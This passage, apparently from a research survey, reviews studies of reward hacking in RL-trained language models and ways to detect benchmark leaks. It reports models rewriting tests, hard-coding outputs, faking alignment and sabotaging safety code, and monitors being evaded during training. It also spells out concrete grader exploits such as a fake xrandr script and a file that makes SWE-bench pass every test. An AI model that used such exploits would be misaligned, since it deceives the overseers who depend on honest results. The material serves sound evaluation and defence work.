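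*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found a threshold of this kind. Agents trained with reinforcement learning had to decide when to use a tool, and superficial features of the prompt predicted which tool the task needed. The agents learned to respond to these features instead of to what the task required, but the effect largely disappeared when the correlation fell below about 80%. That figure comes from one experiment and would change with task difficulty. Agents that were better at using tools also seemed more prone to the shortcut, so greater ability may not protect against it.

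When a leak gives away the answer every time, c is 1 and the honest skill can never overtake it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) put the correct answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. Policies learned to use the leaked answer while still writing out a solution. In one example, the reasoning contained an error that happened to lead to the leaked number. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) trained policies on similar hints and on a faulty verifier until they earned more reward than a policy trained without these loopholes. The policies learned to exploit the loopholes but lost their ability to reason through the tasks.

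### Stopping the hack while the loophole stays open

The researchers also used the `run_tests()` benchmark to test ways to keep a policy from learning a hack that the environment still allows. A monitor flagged hacks during training, and the researchers either penalised the flagged attempts or screened them out of the update. With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%.

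A penalty directly discourages hacking behaviour. Screening is weaker because it removes only the successful hacks. A correct solution that also rewrites `run_tests()` still earns its reward, so the habit can grow.

Real monitors make mistakes. When the monitor's accuracy was simulated at 90%, penalties failed in one of three runs, and the average rate of hacking was 15%. A probe that read the model's activations was only 80% accurate, but it kept hacking at 0% when used with penalties. The probe may have detected something that comes before a hack, such as an intention to rewrite the tests. In runs where hacking broke out, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. The policies may have learned to evade them, but there were too few such runs to be sure.

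### The coin at the end of the level

Fixing a leak later doesn't undo what the model learned from it. The best-known early demonstration used CoinRun, one of the Procgen video games, in which an agent starts on the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

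The reward was correct throughout, since agents received it only for reaching the coin. But the generator had made "reach the coin" and "run right" equivalent, and the agents learned to run right, which was easier. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents kept using the cheese's location until it could appear over quite a large area.

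### Fewer than two hundred bad examples

A model can also carry over a hack from an earlier stage of training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic game in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the problem file and the test file, so it can solve the problem, change the target to something easier, or make the test accept any answer.

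Only two of the eight models trained on this game with GRPO learned to hack. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the about 1.2% (fewer than 200) that passed by cheating. Nobody had told o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution.

After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B began hacking within 100 steps, and its hacking rate reached 96%. Qwen3-8B also came to hack in most attempts, while Llama-3.1-8B barely hacked. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout, so that model's hacking depended on those few examples. In terms of the advantage formula, the examples raised the starting rate of hacking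 enough for groups to contain hacks.

The examples also affected how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test file, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack without any examples, changed the target.

The behaviour spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems where the models could see some of the tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models couldn't rewrite the tests here, so they hard-coded the expected outputs, which suggests that they had learned something more general than a single trick. A language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial. Penalising hacks during the original training lowered the rate on HumanEval to 15%, which supports the link between hacking in training and cheating on HumanEval.

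### From hacking to sabotage

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the effects of learning to hack spread much further. They trained Claude models in coding environments they knew to be hackable, taken from Anthropic's production training. The models learned about the hacks from either the prompt or invented documents describing them. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, models that learned to hack went on to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code for safety research. This is *emergent misalignment*, harmful behaviour in settings unrelated to the training that caused it.

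In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open-weight models. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most settings. After training on documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did.

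Misalignment followed less reliably. The worst Olmo model behaved badly in 12.8% of cases, averaged over six tests. One test, which gave it a chance to frame a colleague, had a rate of 65% and accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. A model given the same training without hacks also drifted slightly towards misalignment, and in two models the documents increased misalignment before reinforcement learning began. Hacking therefore caused only some of the measured misalignment. The results support a real but uneven effect, which may depend on details of Anthropic's training that outsiders can't check.

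One remedy Anthropic tested, *inoculation prompting*, tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable. This greatly reduced the spread from hacking to other misbehaviour, but it is less dependable at preventing hacking itself. In Countdown-Code, it nearly eliminated hacking once the prompt was gone but slowed the learning of honest solutions. In the `run_tests()` benchmark, some policies still hacked almost every time. The message also does not seem to work in every form. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and these did not prevent emergent misalignment.

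A model that rarely hacks visibly may still have the capability to do so. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) examines what a policy learns before it starts to hack, including how to predict what the verifier will accept. Zhang notes that when part of the experiment used an accurate reward, hacking fell to 3% but the underlying capability persisted.

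### Does a model have to know it is cheating?

The evidence that hacking leads to broader misalignment comes almost entirely from cases where the policy has the information to recognise that it is cheating, as when it rewrites a test after reading an instruction not to. The models in the Anthropic study and its reproduction had read descriptions of the hacks, and Countdown-Code involved tampering with files. A policy that answers "true" because a puzzle has many rules also earns reward without the intended work, but it may have no representation of having done anything wrong.

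Results from inoculation prompting suggest that this difference matters. The same hack, earning the same reward, can lead to less misbehaviour elsewhere when the prompt has made it acceptable. If so, the model partly learns that it is the kind of model that breaks rules, which it would not learn from using a cue that no rule forbids. Zhang similarly argues that the wrong programs that pass weak tests lack the meaning of cheating, but did not test the models for misalignment.

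Some cases fall in between. A policy that copies an answer from a problem's ID may or may not recognise it as a leak, and training on correct solutions that contained reasoning about the tests, but no cheating, still made GPT-4o-mini hack more. The CoinRun and logic puzzle experiments show that a model that learns a purely statistical cue carries the shortcut into new settings and fails there. Neither experiment tested for deception or sabotage, and the CoinRun agents had no language, so they could not have understood a rule against running right.

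## How can simple statistical tests find a leak before training?

Designers can find many leaks without training a policy, by taking a method that plainly can't do the task and checking its score on the data. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most compute. The first three need only the data, the grader and a small classifier, while the rest also need an existing language model.

| Test | What the designer does | Sign of a leak |
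|---|---|---|
| Constant and random answers | Scores fixed, random and empty responses with the real grader | A score above the assumed chance level |
| Partial-input baseline | Trains a classifier on part of each item, too little to solve it | Accuracy above the best constant answer |
| Surface classifier | Trains a simple classifier on word counts, lengths and similar features | Accuracy above the best constant answer |
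| Removal | Deletes information the task needs, then tests a model | Accuracy that stays above the floor |
| Meaning-preserving change | Renames or rewords an item without changing what counts as correct | Responses that passed before and now fail |
| Second generator | Tests a model on items from an independently written generator | A large drop in accuracy |

The constant-answer floor depends on the metric as well as the data. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, audited benchmarks in which a model reads the log of a failed agent run and names the step or agent at fault. On the Aegis benchmark, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on micro-F1, which gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only exactly correct sets of agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. A designer should therefore score constant answers with the exact formula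 that will serve as the reward.

### Reading half of the problem

Partial-input baselines became well known through *natural language inference*, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). Doing this properly requires the premise, but in 2018 two teams trained classifiers that saw only the hypothesis.

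In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used an off-the-shelf classifier based on words and word pairs. It scored 67.0% on the SNLI dataset, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label.

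The cues came from how people had written the data. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" were uncommon but strongly indicated a contradiction. To write a hypothesis that followed from the caption, some workers replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". The example in their instructions contained both "animals" and "outdoors", which probably encouraged this. An example in a language model's prompt could similarly affect the wording of everything the model generates.

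Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets. The scores are percentages.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses and labels | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote a hypothesis for each label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | People wrote a hypothesis for each label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
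| SPR | Converted from another dataset | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | People labelled existing pairs | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | People labelled existing pairs | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | Converted from another dataset | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| ADD-1 | People labelled existing pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | People labelled existing pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| DPR | Converted from another dataset | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| MPE | People labelled existing pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |

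On SPR, the classifier beat 80.6%, the best published result for models that saw both sentences. On DPR, it did no better than guessing, even though a reader wouldn't need the premise. Each DPR hypothesis repeats the whole premise with a noun in place of a pronoun, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". The right and wrong versions contain almost the same words, which leaves few surface cues, but DPR also has only about 3,400 items, which may be too few for the classifier to learn from.

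Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI. The classifiers scored 64% and 72% on SNLI's evaluation items, and 82% and 88% on items GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain the same cues as the crowd workers', but more consistently.

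For an agent's trajectory, the partial input can be a single step. In the benchmark Who&When Pro, the designers made agents fail by adding an instruction to the prompt at one step. Xu and Gao trained a classifier that scored each step's text without seeing any other step. It picked the faulty step in all 311 runs of a text-game agent, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, picked it in 58.8%. An even simpler rule, choosing the last step with any reasoning text, was right 99.7% of the time because the injection procedure left no reasoning text after the faulty step.

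### Counting words in 19 benchmarks

A surface classifier can use the whole item, but only through features too shallow to solve it. Pacchiardi and colleagues built 13 sets of features for each of their 19 benchmarks. Twelve counted words, word fragments and pairs of them in different ways, and one measured readability and vocabulary variety. They used *logistic regression*, which weights each feature and adds up the results. They chose the best settings on one part of the data and measured performance on another.

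The benchmarks had between two and seven possible answers, so raw accuracies weren't comparable. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore used *Cohen's kappa*,

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Here P_o is the classifier's accuracy, and P_e is the accuracy it would reach by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance accuracy, and 1 means perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 60% gives a kappa of 0.2 when there are two equally common answers and 0.5 when there are five.

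The definition of chance matters when answers are skewed. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) defines chance agreement, Cohen's P_e, as the rate at which two independent labellers with the same label frequencies would agree. If 90% of answers are "no", a classifier that always answers "no" has a P_e of 0.9 and a kappa of 0. Someone who assumed that chance was 50% would calculate a kappa of 0.8 and report a strong cue in the text, although the skew alone produced that score.

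Kappa exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. Most of these fell between 0.21 and 0.60, the range usually described as fair to moderate agreement. SpaceNLI, a test of spatial inference, and Corporate Lobbying, a legal test, were consistently above 0.6. On nine benchmarks, the readability and vocabulary measures did better in validation than any word count, so an audit that only looks for suspicious words uses the wrong features for many datasets.

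Pacchiardi and colleagues treated a kappa of 0.2 as the lowest value worth noticing, following a scale designed for agreement between human raters. That threshold is too lenient for training data, because a kappa just below 0.2 on a balanced yes/no set means that a policy could score almost 60% without doing the task.

### Is 55% better than chance?

Suppose a surface classifier scores 55% on a balanced yes/no set. With n independent test items, the standard error of a guesser's accuracy is √(0.25/n). For 100 items, that is 5 percentage points, and a guesser would score 55% or more about 18% of the time. For 1,000 items, it is 1.6 points, and a guesser would score that high less than 0.1% of the time.

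The designer will probably try many features, though. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about five of 100 useless features will look informative. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of features tried, which increases the number of items needed:

| | One feature tried | 100 features tried |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for p (one-sided) | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Items needed for an observed 55% to pass | 271 | 1,083 |
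| Items needed to catch a true 55% cue four times in five | about 620 | about 1,700 |

The last row is the one to use when planning a test. A cue whose true accuracy is 55% will score below 55% in about half of all samples, so a test with 271 items would miss it about half the time.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is stricter than a first screening needs. The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most (rank / m) × the tolerated share, and flags that feature and all those ranked before it. Designers can also choose the best feature on one half of the data and test only that feature on the other half, which needs no correction.

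All of these calculations assume independent items, but generators often produce related ones. If a program makes ten rewordings of each puzzle, 1,000 items may carry little more information than 100. If rewordings of the same puzzle appear in both the classifier's training and test sets, it can also score well by memorising puzzles. Xu and Gao therefore kept all records from each task in the same set and calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks.

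A designer who owns the generator can produce more items, but then tiny cues become statistically significant. With 100,000 items, a single feature that predicts the answer with 50.5% accuracy passes even a threshold corrected for testing 50 features. At that sample size, a cue's size and its distribution across items are more useful than its p-value. An accuracy of 55% could mean a weak cue in every item, or a perfect cue in a tenth of the items and guesswork on the rest. A policy could learn the perfect cue much more easily. Poliak and colleagues looked for such cases by counting the sentences that contain at least one word strongly tied to a single label.

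### Labels that neither half contains

A partial-input baseline that fails shows only that one classifier found nothing in one part of the input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made this point by planting a leak in SNLI that no such baseline could find. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the pair gave away the label:

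| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. But a model that uses both can label every item correctly without understanding any of the sentences.

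Feng and colleagues found a milder version in the real data. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the classifier solved about 15% of the items it had previously failed. It learned, for example, that "The young boy is crying" contradicts a premise ending in "camera". They call this an artefact because the extra word looks useless to a person. That is debatable in this example, since people tend to smile for cameras, but a model that relies on the word still ignores nearly all of the premise.

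### Why two audits of CLADDER disagree

Clarke and colleagues' random forest scored 87% on CLADDER, although they write that the 2024 word-count audit by Pacchiardi and colleagues found it among the benchmarks least susceptible to shortcuts. The audit doesn't single out CLADDER in its discussion and reports its kappa only in a chart, with one value for each set of features. Ten of the audit's 19 benchmarks had a kappa of 0.2 or less, so if CLADDER was among the least susceptible, its kappa would be no higher than 0.2. If the answers are balanced, that means at most about 60% accuracy, whereas the forest's 87% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74.

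Both results can be correct, because CLADDER's main cue has the same structure as Feng and colleagues' code words. The rule for average treatment effects needs both the comparison of the two probabilities and the direction of the question:

| Second probability | Question asks about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | An increase | Yes |
| Higher | A decrease | No |
| Lower | An increase | No |
| Lower | A decrease | Yes |

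If the four cases are equally common, neither fact predicts the answer by itself. Logistic regression only adds up separate contributions, so its best fit gives both facts a weight of zero and it scores 50%. A decision tree can check one fact and then the other. A word counter has the further problem that it treats "42%" and "43%" as unrelated words, so it can't tell which is larger. Clarke and colleagues gave their forest the probabilities as numbers, along with a feature for whether the first exceeded the second.

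Clarke and colleagues chose some of those features after studying the generator, which an ordinary audit might not do. But a second forest, given a general-purpose BERT summary of the question plus the raw probabilities, still scored 76.2%. A designer could therefore have found much of the leak without knowing where to look, by keeping numbers as numbers and using a classifier that can combine features. The two audits also used different CLADDER items, which may account for some of the gap. Running logistic regression on Clarke and colleagues' features, and a forest on the word counts, would show how much of the gap comes from the features and how much from the classifier.

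### Finding out whether a model uses the cue

A successful baseline proves that a cue exists but doesn't show whether a language model relies on it. A common check is to compare a model's accuracy on the test items the baseline got right with its accuracy on those it got wrong. Gururangan and colleagues did this with three language-inference models. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the others.

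Pacchiardi and colleagues applied the same idea to 44 language models from 11 families. Four families (Meta, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Writer) did better on the predictable items, with corrected p-values between 0.05 and 0.1. This is weak evidence, partly because two of those families had only two models each. The items that a word counter gets right may also be easier for a model that reasons properly. If so, every model tested on those items would show the same difference, and testing more models wouldn't reveal its cause.

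Removing information, as Clarke and colleagues did with CLADDER, gives more direct evidence, because a model that needs the missing text should score no better than chance without it. But the result can be misleading. The score may stay high because the model can guess sensibly from general knowledge, or drop because the question is oddly incomplete.

Moving the cue while leaving the correct answer in place avoids much of this difficulty. In the text-game runs where reasoning stopped at the faulty step, Xu and Gao had a language model write plausible reasoning for all the later steps. The fault stayed where it was, but the last step with reasoning was now the end of the run. They tested judges straight out of the box and judges that they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels:

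| Judge | Accuracy on original runs | Points lost when the cue moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100% | 31–36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100% | 98–99 |

The single-step classifier, whose input doesn't show where the reasoning stops, also lost 9 points, so the added text itself explains losses of about that size. The fine-tuned judges lost far more because training on the leaky labels had made them depend on the gap in the text, which their near-perfect scores did not reveal. The out-of-the-box judges barely used the same cue, though it was available to them. A designer who tests only existing models could therefore conclude that a leak is harmless, then train a new model that depends on it.

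### Renaming the trains

When a task has many correct answers, a designer can change the item after the model has responded and check whether the response still works. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) did this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

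An ordinary verifier runs the proposed rule on the listed trains and checks the labels. A model can pass this check without finding any pattern by writing "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" for each train. The *isomorphic perturbation test* checks the response again after replacing every train and car name with a new one. Colours and other attributes stay the same, so a real rule still works, but a list of the old names no longer matches anything. Helff and colleagues count a response as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

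They gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four levels of difficulty. Accuracy here means the share of puzzles solved under the stricter check.

| Model | Accuracy, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
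| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% instead of 3% with the ordinary verifier. Some shortcuts were also disguised. For example, GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a general rule but only listed the individual cars by name.

Helff and colleagues conclude that such shortcuts are systematic in models trained with RLVR and absent in others. None of the models without RLVR produced a shortcut, but calling shortcuts systematic in RLVR-trained models is too strong. GPT-5 nano produced almost three-quarters of them, and two of the three OLMo models produced none despite being trained with RLVR. Helff and colleagues also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Among the comparison models, the Ministral family wrote valid logic programs only about half the time, so it had fewer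 chances to pass either check.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on these puzzles, one with each verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the two rewards began to diverge around step 250, and by step 500 the model was scoring about 3.5 points higher on a 10-point scale than its rules deserved. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

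*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) classifies this test as a way to diagnose a model after training, but a designer can also apply it before training to the outputs of existing models. The designer can also use the renamed puzzle as the verifier from the start, since that requires only one more run of the proposed rule.

The test catches only responses that depend on names. Renaming every adjective in a SimpleLogic puzzle would leave the number of rules unchanged, so a model that answered "true" whenever there were many rules would still pass. The change has to alter the suspected cue, and a paraphrase may not. When Xu and Gao had a language model reword the faulty steps, their single-step classifier still found 273 of 285 without retraining.

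### A second generator

A designer can look for a leak without guessing the cue by testing the model on items from an independently written generator. In the logic-puzzle and integration experiments, this test exposed models that had scored almost perfectly on data from their own generator. But accuracy may also drop because the new items are harder or worded in an unfamiliar way. The designer can check difficulty by testing a capable model that hasn't trained on either source. Clarke and colleagues made a check like this when they generated their new CLADDER items. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on them and between 94.1% and 95.2% on the four public versions, so the new items were about as hard.

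High accuracy on the second generator is also ambiguous, because two generators can share a leak. The forest that Clarke and colleagues trained on CLADDER also did well on CounterBench. A designer can look for shared leaks before training by fitting a surface classifier to one generator's items and testing it on the other's. If the classifier beats chance on both, a policy could use the same features to do so, and testing it on the second generator would not reveal the leak. If the classifier beats chance only on the first generator's items, the second generator is a useful test of whether a trained policy has picked up that cue.

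## How do attacks and trajectory reviews find what statistics miss?

A surface classifier works on a table with one row per item and one column per feature. Many weaknesses of agent environments don't fit in such a table because they appear only when an agent takes a particular series of actions. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The verifier runs a standard program, `xrandr`, and checks its output for the three resolutions. Agents passed without setting up a display by building empty packages with the names of the required software, launching a dummy process that looked like the display server, or replacing `xrandr` with a script that printed the three expected lines.

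A word count would not have revealed any of this, so the designer needs an adversary, usually a language model told to cheat. An adversary finds leaks and ways to tamper with the grader in the same search, and the designer has to fix both because a policy gets the same reward for exploiting either.

### Attacking a whole benchmark

BenchJack, a system that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built for auditing benchmarks, takes a coding agent through three stages:

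1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent reads the benchmark's code, lists the tasks, and maps every point where the grader handles something that a tested model controls.
2. **Flaw scan.** It checks the code for eight classes of flaw, such as reference answers within the model's reach, graders that execute text the model wrote, and loose string matching.
3. **Exploit construction.** It writes a program that scores as high as possible without solving any task. The program has to go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model in a real run.

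The last stage separates flaws that matter from flaws that don't. Unrestricted internet access, for example, is harmless if nothing useful is online.

BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. On many tasks in WebArena, a test of web navigation, the grader accepts any reply that contains the right string, so a single reply listing every number from 0 to 999, plus "yes" and "no", passes many of them. On SWE-bench, a nine-line file makes the testing software report every test as passed. Most of the flaws affected either one task or the entire benchmark, and the near-perfect scores came from those that affected the entire benchmark.

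Wang and colleagues had another coding agent patch each benchmark, then attacked it again. The original exploits almost always stopped working, but on six of the ten benchmarks, new ones still worked on at least half as many tasks as before. On the other four (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), three rounds of patching cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly all to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

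These four had held up best in the first round, so the result is weak evidence about benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where the agent's code and the grader run in the same container. Wang and colleagues argue that patches can't fix that design. A result of zero also means only that BenchJack found no further exploit.

### An attacker, a fixer and a solver

Zhong and colleagues had three frontier models attack 1,968 command-line tasks one at a time, trying to pass each without doing the work. The models did not see the verifier's code, and they succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). A language-model judge classified 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks rather than honest solutions. The researchers checked the first 49 flagged environments by hand and found no false alarms. With a sample this small, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 6%, and the check doesn't measure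 how many hackable tasks the attackers missed.

The team built a loop of three models to repair such tasks. A *hacker*, which can read the verifier's code, looks for an exploit. A *fixer* changes the verifier to reject that exploit, and a *solver* then attempts the task honestly. The change is kept only if the solver passes, and the hacker then attacks the new version.

An experiment on KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics chips, shows why the solver matters. To save time, the team used each task's reference solution instead of a solver. The fixers blocked a standard PyTorch function that the reference solutions never call, although the task instructions recommend it. The final verifier stopped all the test attacks, but it also rejected every honest attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. After the team had a model relax the two defences responsible, the verifier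 accepted 98% and 92% of their honest attempts, respectively, and still stopped the attacks.

The team used a real solver on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of its honest attempts that the verifiers accepted also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one debugging task, the fixer had added a check against a reference calculation, which caught cheats but also rejected a legitimate change to the method.

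Xiaomi's attacking agent probed the cleaned environments until its attacks failed. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the agent began with exploits that the team had seen in early training runs, such as recovering a solution from a cache, and then looked for new ones.

For coding tasks, Xiaomi also has a coding agent attempt each task four times and an auditing agent compare the patches and logs with the tests. The tests may be too weak if a solution that looks wrong passes, or too strict if one that looks right fails. An attacker would never discover that tests are too strict.

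### What a hackability rate describes

In a follow-up study, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved grading into a separate sandbox that receives only the agent's output files. They then ran a similar loop with a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows how often three stronger models hacked the same 102 Terminal Bench tasks, as a percentage of single attempts.

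| Attacker | Original, verifier hidden | Original, verifier visible | Hardened, verifier hidden | Hardened, verifier visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 83.3 | 8.2 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 | 82.4 | 7.8 | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 | 99.3 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

Within each column the tests are the same, so the differences come from the attackers. When the verifier was hidden, Claude Opus 5 hacked the original tasks at three times Gemini's rate. Showing Gemini the verifier's code raised its rate by an even larger factor. A hackability rate therefore depends on the attacker and what it can see, as well as on the tests.

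The rates in the "hidden" columns probably understate the danger during training. They match training in that a policy usually can't see the verifier, but they are for single attempts by an attacker that never learns, while a policy makes many attempts and learns from the reward after each.

Rates also depend on how researchers count. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, Zhong and colleagues report 13 as hackable and Zeng and colleagues report 47. Both papers give a total of 3,632 hack trajectories, the same number as in the public dataset that Bercovich, Segal and colleagues released in *Terminal Wrench* (2026), so both figures probably come from the same attacks. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates across overlapping benchmarks, which may explain the gap. BenchJack, which could read the code and attack the shared grading setup, hacked nearly all the tasks in its 89-task version of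 Terminal Bench.

### Running the wrong patch beside the right one

These audits mostly rely on a model to decide whether a passing solution is a hack. The November 2026 version of Rajan's audit of coding environments uses execution instead. To count as an *exploit*, a patch has to pass the tests but give a different result from the gold patch on at least one input. A task that lets any exploit through counts as *hackable*. The procedure has four steps:

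1. An attacking model sees the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. It proposes up to three patches that should pass without solving the problem.
2. The tests run on each patch the attacker is confident about.
3. A text comparison removes passing patches that match the gold patch apart from spacing, comments and similar trivia.
4. Another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The script runs twice with the gold patch, to remove inputs with unstable results, and once with the attacker's patch. Any remaining difference makes the patch an exploit.

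The attacks covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable, counting only inputs that the bug report states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, gold patch withheld | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The stronger attacker more than doubled the share of tasks hacked, and repeated runs raised it further. Sonnet 5.5 with the gold excerpt hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, and 35 different tasks (71%) across all three.

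Some exploits were blatant. One patch was supposed to convert any block of binary data but always returned the text from the test. Another checked which function had called it and changed its behaviour only inside two of the tests.

The text comparison was essential because the shortest way to pass the tests for a small bug is often to fix the bug, and an audit that treated every pass as a hack would count these correct fixes as hacks. Three of the 14 tasks that Sonnet 4 passed had accepted only the correct fix. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the gold patch, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the gold patch, compared with 4% when it could.

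Rajan's definition is still broad, because a patch that differs from the gold patch on an input the bug report never mentions may be a valid alternative. The last column is therefore better evidence of bad tests, though a script with so few inputs can also miss real differences.

Rajan also looked for signs that weak tests inflate public scores. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench, pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. But the gap was nearly as large, 27.1 points, for tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 had passed the tests in any way, whether with a hack or a correct fix. Most of the gap therefore reflects how easy the tasks are to pass. A modest extra effect remained after Rajan combined three attack runs.

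### Wrong fixes in training data

The same method can check data that a model has already trained on. Rajan ran a sample of patches from the 5,016 test-passing trajectories used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B alongside the gold fixes.

| Result | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared by execution | 873 | 100% |
| Different from the gold fix on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Different on an input the bug report describes | 169 | 19.4% |
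| Judged a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

The 60 include a login service that no longer checked signatures, a registry that loaded only 400 of its 589 entries, and the patch that detected the tests' random seeds. Most of the other differences on described inputs were harmless, such as results returned in a different order.

The first three rows were established by execution, but a language model made the final judgement. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 patches classified as wrong and classified 32 others as wrong. The share is therefore 6.4% counting only patches that both models classified as wrong, and 10.5% counting those that at least one did. No person labelled the cases. The sample left out patches whose text matched the gold fix, so the share across the whole dataset would be slightly lower. On R2E-Gym, another public training set, the method found 5.4%.

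### When the judge is wrong

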